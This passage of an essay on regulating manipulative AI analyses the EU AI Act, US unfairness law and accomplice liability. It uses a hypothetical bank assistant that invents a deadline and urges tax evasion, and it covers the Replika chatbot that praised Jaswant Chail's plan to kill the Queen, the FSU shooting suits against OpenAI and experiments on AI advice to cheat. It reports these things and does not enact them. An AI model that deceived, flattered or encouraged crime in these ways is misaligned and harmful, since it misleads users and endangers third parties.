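The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of either ban. The amendment added bans on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, neither of which depends on influencing anyone's behaviour. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The guidelines of February 2025 don't cover them. The guidelines are also not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

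Enforcement has barely begun. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum says they became enforceable that August, but in early 2026 it knew of no action by any regulator. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems from companies that also made the underlying model, so a national authority would normally oversee a bank's assistant that runs on another company's model.

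The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No case under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December, so it is uncertain how strictly regulators and courts will read its conditions.

### The American unfairness test

US law has a test for unfair business practices that is based on harm and sets no condition about technique. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, set out this test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress added it to the agency's governing statute in 1994. The FTC has no authority over banks, but in 2010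 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nearly the same test for financial products.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety. The FTC wrote in its 1980 statement that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, so the American test is narrower in this respect than the EU ban. A companion app that made its users miserable without costing them money or endangering their health might not count as causing substantial injury.

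The condition about avoidable injury leaves people free to make bad choices. In 2016, a federal court found Amazon liable for charging parents for purchases their children made inside apps without permission. Many parents didn't know that an app could charge them, so they had no reasonable way to avoid the charges. The weighing of benefits has no direct counterpart in Article 5(1)(a), although the European Commission does some weighing when it decides whether harm is significant.

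### The savings case under both tests

The invented deadline in B is a deceptive technique, and it made the customer move her money. But she gained, so Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the deadline is reasonably likely to do someone significant harm. It could be if the assistant told everyone the same lie, including people the fund didn't suit. If it lied only to customers who stood to gain, the ban wouldn't apply. The American unfairness test wouldn't be met either, because there is no substantial injury.

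Both legal systems still forbid the false deadline under other rules. The EU's consumer law lists practices that are always unfair, including rushing people by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. In the US, a separate rule against deception covers claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something relevant to their choice, and regulators do not have to prove injury. The harm tests therefore cover only part of what the law on influence protects.

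In C, by contrast, losing access to money for care could well be a significant financial harm, but if the assistant explained the early withdrawal penalty and asked about the customer's plans, it used none of the banned techniques. If it left out the penalty, it may have deceived her, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a banned technique, but it doesn't apply just because the customer is retired. The assistant would have to exploit a weakness due to her age, for instance by pressing the account on older customers who seemed confused.

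She would have trouble under the American test too, because customers who know about the penalty can choose another account. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm also depends on how one describes the practice. Suppose that 10,000 retired customers take the account, and 9,700 earn an extra $400 each while 300 need their money early and lose $6,000 each. The gains come to $3.88 million and the losses to $1.8 million, so recommending the account does more good than harm. But the bank could have kept nearly all the gains and prevented many of the losses by having the assistant ask one question about care. The practice therefore has little in its favour if one describes it as recommending the account without asking that question.

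On the harm view, the recommendation is a hazard to those 300 people no matter how honest the assistant was. Neither law goes that far, because both also take the customer's judgement into account. Article 5(1)(a) requires a manipulative technique or something like it. The American test excuses harm that people could have avoided, and clear, honest information is usually what allows them to avoid it.

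### Paternalism and consent

If likely harm is enough to make influence hazardous, then an honest article that inspires readers to climb the Alps is hazardous, because mountaineering kills people. So is an AI assistant that recommends winter routes. Critics call this paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, which Mill opposed.

A rule that stops an assistant from describing winter routes limits what the climber can learn from it, so it is not enough to reply that rules for AI companies restrain the company and leave her free to climb. Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) offers a better answer. It allows the state to protect people from their own choices only when those choices are not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether they are. Mill made a similar point about a man who is about to step on to an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him,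 a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and he knows it, the decision is his. This supports having the assistant warn the climber about avalanches, but not having it refuse to discuss winter routes.

The EU ban similarly requires impaired judgement as well as harm. The European Commission also gives weight to consent. It would permit a language course that uses subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree. Consent counts for less when the influence itself produced it. If a companion app wins a user's trust over months and then asks him to agree to more intimate conversations, his agreement is weak evidence that he isn't being harmed.

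### Who decides what someone's interests are

A software engineer talks to an AI model about his unhappiness, leaves his job and enters a monastery. An official looking at his bank balance would record a financial harm, but the engineer might say his life has never been better. Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

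Feinberg's welfare interests offer a partial answer. Monks and engineers both need their health, so a regulator can protect it without deciding which of them lives better. The EU's categories of harm stay fairly close to such basic needs, but officials still have to judge what is good for people. For example, the European Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. Most smokers would probably agree, but some would rather keep smoking. On the view that bypassing people's judgement is enough to wrong them, the chatbot may wrong even those who are glad to have quit.

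Harm is even harder to judge when influence changes what a person wants. Before his conversations with the model, the engineer wanted a career, and now he wants to pray. He is worse off judged by his earlier wishes, but that standard would also count a good deal of education as harmful. If we judge by his present wishes instead, he has benefited, but so has anyone who is successfully brainwashed. It seems more sensible to ask whether he would still endorse the change if he knew how it came about. But that question is about whether he is the author of his decision, so people who hold the harm view have to rely on the rival view to answer it.

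### Harms too small to count singly

Suppose a shopping assistant flatters its five million users into spending an extra €2 a month each. Few would notice, but together they would lose €120 million a year. The European Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case, so the EU ban probably wouldn't apply. Under the FTC's 1980 statement, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial. The American approach seems better for judging hazards, because the total gives the company its reason to continue.

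Small harms can also build up in one person. *Recital 29* of the AI Act includes harms that accumulate over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent them. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over weeks, months or years, in conversations that each seem insignificant. Labelling the chatbot as a machine may not help, since the harm can occur even if the person knows, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can deepen users' trust.

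This kind of harm is hard to prove because no single conversation caused it, and the person might have become ill anyway. Comparing many users with similar people who don't use the chatbot is more informative than reading any one transcript, and researchers have begun to run trials on users' wellbeing.

### Manipulation that the ban misses

Boine (2025) goes further than Krook, arguing in a doctoral thesis in law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, that the EU's rules rest on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, and that the ban therefore leaves out a wide range of manipulative practices. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the ban's threshold as high and some of its conditions as highly subjective. The European Commission wants the ban read narrowly, partly because the fines for breaching it are the highest in the Act.

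One reply is that other laws fill the gaps. EU consumer law covers misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using dark patterns. But a political movement's chatbot could fall outside both, because it sells nothing and isn't an online platform.

Someone who holds the harm view can accept many of the omissions in Article 5. If a trick leaves people no worse off, they don't object to allowing it. They should be more troubled by honest advice that predictably harms people. An assistant could steer frail customers into five-year accounts for years, explaining every term accurately, without breaking Article 5(1)(a). To stop this, a regulator would have to show under Article 5(1)(b) that the assistant was exploiting the customers' frailty.

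## The view that inducing unlawful conduct marks the line

In variant D, the assistant urges the customer to hide income from the tax authority without telling her anything false. If nobody checks her return, she gains money. Someone who worries only about bypassed judgement, or about harm to her, has little to object to, although other taxpayers must make up the unpaid tax. On a third view, influence is hazardous when it induces someone to break the law, so the assistant went wrong as soon as it urged her to cheat.

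### The case for using the law

People who disagree about whether a guilt trip is manipulation can still look up whether tax evasion is a crime. Legislators whom voters can replace have debated what the law should prohibit in public, and courts have spent centuries working out when one person shares the blame for what another does. A developer who uses the law as the line also avoids deciding privately what millions of users may be talked into doing.

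The best argument for the view is that the law protects people who took no part in the conversation. A man planning a shooting may have thought carefully about his reasons, and he may welcome help. The climber's consent was a good reason to let an assistant describe winter routes to her, but the gunman cannot consent on behalf of the people he would shoot. The EU ban on manipulation also covers harm to others, but only if a manipulative or similar technique led to it, and someone can encourage a willing criminal without using one.

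### What makes a human encourager liable

Lawyers divide most crimes into conduct and a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

Solicitation is asking or encouraging someone to commit a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, the person must encourage specific criminal conduct with the purpose of bringing it about. The crime is complete once the person has asked, so a shopkeeper who offers a neighbour $5,000 to burn down her shop for the insurance is guilty even if the neighbour refuses. England replaced its old offence of incitement in 2007 with offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which also don't require anyone to carry out the crime.

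Under American constitutional law, the state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only when the advocacy amounts to incitement. Mill thought that anyone should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to say it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had said at a rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government, and an Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

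Aiding and abetting means helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that liability required knowing and substantial help that amounted to conscious, culpable participation in the attack. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but they had treated its posts much like everyone else's, and failing to remove those posts was not enough to make them liable. *Taamneh* was a civil case. In criminal cases, American prosecutors usually have to prove that an accomplice wanted the crime to succeed.

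In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld a conviction for causing a death by encouragement. In 2014 Conrad Roy, 18, broke off a suicide attempt because he was frightened. His girlfriend Michelle Carter, 17, told him over the phone to go back, then did nothing to get help while he died. Suicide is not a crime in Massachusetts, so she had no crime to abet. A judge instead convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which required wanton or reckless conduct that caused the death, but not intent to kill. The high court accepted that her pressure had overcome his will just when he wanted to live.

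### Supplying information and urging an act

An answer that only supplies facts is not inducement, just as a chemistry teacher who explains why a mixture explodes is not telling her pupils to cause an explosion.

Someone who supplies facts can still be liable if they intend to help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals. The families would have had a much weaker case against a publisher without that intent, such as the publisher of a chemistry textbook.

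Approval is harder to classify, because it neither supplies nor proposes anything. English judges treated it as encouragement in *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951). The saxophonist Coleman Hawkins had played in London although the terms of his entry to Britain forbade him to work. Herbert Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, had greeted him at the airport, attended the concert and published an enthusiastic account of it. Wilcox hadn't arranged the concert, but the judges upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting. A sycophantic model that praises whatever its user proposes behaves a little like Wilcox.

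The distinction matters for prevention. Refusing to give out dangerous information hinders people who have already decided to commit a crime, but only if they can't easily find the information elsewhere. Withholding approval has the most effect on people who are still undecided.

### When the encourager is a model

A model can produce all the words that these offences involve, but it isn't a legal person, and criminal law applies to human beings and organisations. It also lacks a mental element that a court would recognise. Solicitation fails because nobody had the purpose of bringing about the crime, and aiding and abetting fails because nobody knowingly helped. Recklessness still requires a defendant who took the risk, even though a Massachusetts court can consider what an ordinary person would have realised. Carroll and colleagues' behavioural test might show that a model keeps steering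 users towards crime, which would be a good reason to withdraw it but wouldn't give a prosecutor anyone to charge.

A human can be held liable for a crime that a model induces, most easily when that person used the model for that purpose. A poisoner who gets an unsuspecting child to carry the drink is as guilty as if he had carried it himself, and an extremist who instructs a chatbot to recruit arsonists is in much the same position. A user who commits a crime at a chatbot's urging is also responsible for it, unless he has a defence such as insanity.

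A company that deploys a chatbot has usually given no such instruction, so its liability depends on what its staff knew. Suppose a bank's compliance team reads forty transcripts in which the assistant urges customers to evade tax, and leaves it running because customers like it. Because the team knew what the assistant was doing, a prosecutor could at least argue that leaving it running was reckless. The bank might cite *Taamneh*, but the platforms in that case carried other people's words, while the bank's own product generated the advice to evade tax.

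If nobody read the transcripts but a careful bank would have, the bank may be negligent. Negligence is rarely enough for a serious criminal conviction, but it is the usual basis for claiming damages. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. A developer may be negligent too, for instance if it skipped tests that would have revealed the problem. Causation is often hard to prove in these cases because someone else's free and deliberate crime can break the causal chain, particularly if the company could not have foreseen it.

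### *R v Chail*

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it "very wise" when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

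Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making threats to kill and to possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, with an order that he stay in a psychiatric hospital until he was well enough for prison. The court didn't have to decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai's approval, so its influence on him remains unsettled. The judge found that Chail had begun to act on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Chail had also applied for jobs that he hoped would bring him close to the royal family.

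If a human friend had sent Sarai's messages, English prosecutors could have considered a charge of encouraging murder. They would have needed to prove that the friend intended to encourage the murder or believed that it would happen. The friend could have answered that he thought it was all a fantasy. Sarai was a chatbot, so there was no human sender to question, and prosecutors brought no case against the company behind Replika.

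### The Florida State University shooting

Chail's chatbot approved of his plan, but the allegations in Florida are mostly about information. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (FSU). The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty (WFSU, 2025). The judge had scheduled his trial for 19 October 2026, but his lawyer asked in May for more time, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026).

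In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". His office cited Florida's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as responsible as the person who commits it. It didn't mention that, under Florida's standard jury instructions, an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to be committed. The state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats by users and its rules for reporting crimes to the police, along with lists of managers and employees. These documents could show who knew of a danger, but they are unlikely to reveal anyone at OpenAI who wanted the shooting to happen.

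The state's civil lawsuit, filed on 1 June, avoids this problem. *Complaint* (2026) alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", but the state is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law and for creating a public nuisance. It does not have to prove that either of them wanted anyone to die. The complaint also alleges that Ikner asked how many victims would attract national attention, when the student union was busiest and how his gun worked, and that ChatGPT answered. None of the quoted replies to Ikner tells him to shoot anyone. The alleged answer about publicity may still be the most troubling, since it could give someone who wants notoriety a reason to act.

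OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided facts available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. The opinion article *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), in Reason magazine, adds that someone afraid of school shootings could well ask what would happen after one at FSU. That is a good point about any single question, but it is less convincing about the whole series, if the complaint describes the series accurately. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI looked at such questions together, or should have.

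The widow of a victim of the Florida State University shooting is suing OpenAI for negligence, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A federal judge sent Florida's own suit back to state court after deciding he lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). No court seems to have found that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

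On 8 September, Uthmeier also proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that participates in a crime. The penalties would include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the state could also suspend a company's activity, and that legislators will not consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session.

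The proposal's effect would depend on what state of mind prosecutors had to prove. Uthmeier's office has not specified this, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Prosecutors could hardly ever use the law if they had to prove that executives intended the crime. But if they didn't have to prove anyone's state of mind, a careful company could be guilty because of one conversation in a hundred million. Recklessness would be a workable compromise, since it would cover executives who knew of a serious danger and ignored it. Uthmeier may have a similar standard in mind, since in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) he asks both what executives intended and how aware they were.

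### Whether AI advice makes people cheat

A transcript can show that a chatbot approved of a crime, but not that its approval affected what the person did. Researchers have tested how AI advice affects much smaller misdeeds.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point was worth 50 pence, and one participant in ten was paid. Honest reports would average about 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some of them were already lying. Others first read a short text encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written either by a person or by GPT-J, a small language model that is now obsolete. After AI advice to cheat, the average report was 4.59, so the excess over 3.5 more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09. After AI advice to be honest, it was 4.00, almost the same as with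 no advice. Human advice had much the same effects, and telling people that a machine had written the text made no difference. An earlier version of the study, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used an even older model with 1,572 participants and also found that AI advice corrupted people as much as human advice did.

A likely reason for the asymmetry is that people were already tempted to lie and the advice gave them an excuse. The effect was worth only about 30 pence per person, but it came from a single paragraph by a weak model, which could not answer objections or adapt to the reader.

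A 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, summarised in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), examined people who get a machine to cheat for them. Participants asked for more dishonesty when they could set the machine a broad goal than when they had to dictate each action. Machines were also much more likely than human helpers to carry out fully unethical instructions. Here the person influences the machine, but the machine may again make cheating more comfortable, since its user never has to spell out what she wants.

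Conversations can also change what people consider wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. They became stricter or more lenient, in line with the chatbot's instructions, by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts were larger, at 1.0 to 2.1, while conversations with a control chatbot changed nothing. These effects are very large, but the sample was small, and people may call an act acceptable without being any more likely to do it.

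An experiment from November 2026 supports that caution. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with an AI, some did so with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Neither kind of conversation changed how they split the money. Keeping a prize isn't cheating, so the result doesn't contradict Leib and colleagues, but it shows that people can like an adviser without acting differently.

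It is unclear how often chatbots encourage wrongdoing outside the laboratory. Florida's complaint cites a study in which 19% of teenagers who used chatbots said one had encouraged them to act unethically or illegally, a category that could include anything from copying homework to theft. Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot's approval leads anyone to murder, so the experiments don't settle whether such approval influenced Chail's actions.

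### Unjust laws, lawful harms and protected speech

In 1960 four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a lunch counter that served only white customers and refused to leave. Police arrested many of the people who held similar sit-ins across the South. A chatbot that urged someone to join a sit-in would have been inducing unlawful conduct. A chatbot today would also be inducing unlawful conduct if it encouraged a gay man to keep seeing his partner in a country that imprisons people for gay relationships, although the same words would be harmless in a country where those relationships are legal.

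One reply is to count only laws against acts that nearly every country forbids, such as violence, theft and fraud. This deals with the sit-ins, but someone has to decide which laws to count, and they can't do that from the law alone. The test then loses some of the neutrality that made it attractive.

Another reply draws on Martin Luther King's defence of civil disobedience, which held that someone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and accept the penalty. A model can't go to jail, so when it urges a user to join an illegal protest, the user takes all the risk. This is a good reason for a model to explain the law and the likely penalty and then leave the decision to the user, but it doesn't show that urging a sit-in is as hazardous as urging arson.

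The view also misses a great deal of harm. If a companion app talks a lonely man out of seeing his friends, or an assistant persuades him to spend his savings on lottery tickets, neither has induced a crime. Defenders can only reply, like those who object to bypassed judgement, that their test was never meant to catch every hazard.

Finally, much advocacy of lawbreaking is protected speech, at least in the United States. Someone may publish an essay urging everyone to stop paying taxes, and under *Brandenburg* the state can't punish her unless she is trying to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Sarai's approval would probably have been protected under that test too, since it came well before Chail set out for Windsor.

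But the Constitution limits what the state may punish, not what a developer may train its model to avoid. It also doesn't protect solicitation, which can be criminal even if the crime is months away. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging people to live in the country illegally by reading it to cover only the deliberate solicitation or facilitation of particular unlawful acts. A chatbot that presses one user to commit one crime is closer to solicitation than to the essayist. Courts have yet to settle how far free speech protects AI companies. A judge in a suit over a user's suicide rejected some of the defendants' free speech arguments, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a victim of the FSU shooting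 argues that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit.

### What the view says about the savings case

On this view, D is hazardous whether or not the customer takes the advice, because the assistant urged a particular person to commit a particular crime that would harm people outside the conversation. A bank employee who deliberately did the same could be guilty of a crime. In the US, for instance, it is a felony to willfully advise someone to file a false tax return. A branch manager who wrote the advice into the assistant's instructions would have no better defence.

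If the model came up with the advice by itself, the hazard is the same but there may be nobody to convict. Even a law designed to hold companies liable can fail to cover this case. Under a British law in force since 2017, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it criminally facilitates tax evasion, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew. But a person must have done the facilitating, so a bank would not commit the offence if its AI assistant, which isn't a person, facilitated the evasion by itself.

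The verdict also depends on what the assistant wrote. Suppose the customer asks how the tax authority finds out about interest, and the assistant answers that banks report it. That answer is accurate and will probably keep her honest. If she says she wants to hide $20,000 and the assistant lists places where nobody will look, it is helping her evade tax, although it hasn't urged her to do anything. If it adds that everybody does this, it is also encouraging her, and the die-rolling experiment suggests that this is enough encouragement for some people.

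## The view that damage to collective decisions is a separate hazard

In variant E, half a million depositors act at once on the assistant's accurate warning about uninsured savings, and the bank can't pay them all. Nobody is tricked or breaks a law, and any one customer would be sensible to follow the warning. On a fourth view, influence can be hazardous even then, because it can damage the institutions that combine many people's choices, such as elections and opinion surveys.

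### Criticising a structure

Some political philosophers distinguish between interactional and structural criticism of a practice. Interactional criticism concerns what one party does to another and whether this violates a person's claim, such as a claim not to be deceived. Structural criticism concerns the effects that accumulate once the practice is widespread, including who gains power and knowledge, even if each individual effect is tiny. Nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution of power, so a structure can be bad even if no one living under it has been wronged.

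An inspector could look for bypassed judgement, harm to the listener or inducement to crime in a single transcript, but some damage to collective decisions would not show up there. Suppose a chatbot's summaries of an election lead one reader in 300 to switch from one candidate to her rival. A reader who switches loses almost nothing, because her vote is very unlikely to decide the election. But if three million voters read the summaries, 10,000 switch and the margin changes by 20,000 votes, far more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. Whoever controls the summaries therefore has power over the whole electorate while hardly affecting any individual voter.

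Laws built around harm to individuals fit such cases badly. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) argues that the EU's ban on manipulative AI could in principle cover the targeting of individual voters, but that significant harm and a direct causal link are very hard to show. The AI Act also treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but it is difficult to prove what a system with many uses is intended for. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to the structural view, because it lists the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations as a risk and notes that this could undermine democratic processes.

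*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes institutions as systems that process information in three stages. At the input stage, people submit votes, comments, petitions and complaints. At the processing stage, officials or procedures combine these into a decision. At the feedback stage, the institution announces the decision in a form that people can understand, dispute and respond to next time. AI can break the links between these stages even if each output is harmless on its own. A developer can train a model not to produce toxic comments, but a million polite comments that violate no policy can still overwhelm the agency that has to read them.

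### Four conditions for a sound result

Combining many people's choices gives a result worth having only under certain conditions, and four of them matter most here.

The input to collective decisions has to come from real people. A survey of a thousand adults is informative because real adults answered it, and officials learn little from a public consultation if they can't tell residents from fake respondents.

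Pooling people's judgments helps only if they don't all make the same error. When visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be very accurate. If they have all read the same wrong figure on a poster, averaging doesn't correct the error.

Everyone entitled to take part in a collective decision must be able to do so. An election can still work if some people stay at home, but obstacles that fall mainly on one group can change its result.

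Finally, the losers have to accept the result. An election settles a dispute only if the defeated side concedes and tries again next time. Unlike the other conditions, which concern the input, this one belongs to the feedback stage.

Institutions don't depend equally on all four. A consultation can work with few participants if officials want arguments rather than a headcount. A market doesn't need anyone to concede defeat, but traders will leave it if they think the prices are rigged.

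### The jury theorem

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, depends on voters' errors being independent. If they are, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a question with one right answer, the majority is right more often than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On average, 55.55 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about one standard deviation below the average and happens about 16% of the time.

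Now suppose that 30 of them follow an AI assistant that is also right 55% of the time. Nobody has become less accurate, but the 30 now vote as a block. When the assistant is right, a correct majority needs only 21 of the other 71 votes and practically always gets them. When the assistant is wrong, a correct majority needs 51 of those 71, which happens about three times in a thousand. The majority is therefore right about 55% of the time, almost exactly as often as the assistant.

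The same calculation works for other numbers of followers and for better assistants.

| Who follows an assistant | How often the assistant is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 84% |
| 10 voters | 55% | 75% |
| 30 voters | 55% | 55% |
| 15 voters follow one, 15 follow another | 55% each, independently | 70% |
| 30 voters | 75% | 75% |
| 30 voters | 90% | 90% |

An assistant that is right 75% of the time helps each of its 30 followers, who were right only 55% of the time without it. But it lowers the accuracy of the majority from 84% to 75%. A developer who tested the assistant on one user at a time would see only the improvement in individual accuracy.

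The theorem exaggerates the danger in two ways. Voters' errors were never independent, since people share newspapers, families and churches, so the 84% overstates how well voting worked before AI. Also, few people follow an assistant completely. The theorem covers only part of what elections do. It fits questions of fact best, such as whether a candidate took bribes, but voters also have different interests and values, on which there may be no right answer.

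### Shared steering

Some voters hand the decision to a chatbot. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to The New Republic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a Californian who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by a race with 61 candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that four of five chatbots gave NPR lists of candidates to vote for when pressed. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes experiments in which chatbots told to promote a candidate swayed voters.

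It is less clear whether these voters are being steered in the same direction, but there are reasons to expect some shared slant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that language models express a narrower range of ideas than people do. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. A researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer thinks chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots pick up more easily, such as bullet points. A campaign that learns what one popular model picks up could reach all of that model's users.

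So far, though, campaigns don't seem to dominate the answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 1.6 million citations in answers from seven AI platforms. Campaign websites accounted for 4.6% of the citations, and local and regional news outlets for 17%. If an assistant relies on many independent newsrooms, its users may have fewer errors in common than if they all read one newspaper.

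Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers also differ between users. The researchers she interviewed think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. If the variation is random, fewer people would share each error, so the errors would do less damage. But if a sycophantic model gives conservatives one set of errors and progressives another, people within each camp still share the same errors, and each camp becomes harder to correct.

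Surveys have a version of the same problem. The respondents may be real people who ask the same few models what to write. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use of language models approaches one third in online tasks that involve a lot of writing, and the model can distort the answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a researcher studying public opinion can't easily tell which.

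### Counterfeit participants

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million, many of which used real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names. The FCC repealed the rules and said it had considered the substance of comments rather than their number. If so, the fakes may not have changed the decision, but they made it much harder to learn from the comments what the public wanted.

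Many of the fake comments in 2017 repeated the same phrases, which helped researchers spot them. A language model can word every comment differently at almost no cost. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that agencies often have a legal duty to process what they receive, and have relied on the effort of writing a comment to keep the numbers manageable. People can overwhelm an office even without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.

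Checking identities would stop invented commenters, but it wouldn't restore all the lost information. An official who reads a long, carefully argued letter may infer that its sender cares a lot and knows the subject. If anyone can get such a letter from a chatbot in ten seconds, it is no longer reliable evidence of either, even when the sender is real and sincere. Agencies could respond with complicated forms or fees, but these would shut out people with little time or money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer redesigned consultations, such as platforms on which people vote on each other's statements, or panels of citizens chosen by lot. Both still need a way to confirm that participants are human.

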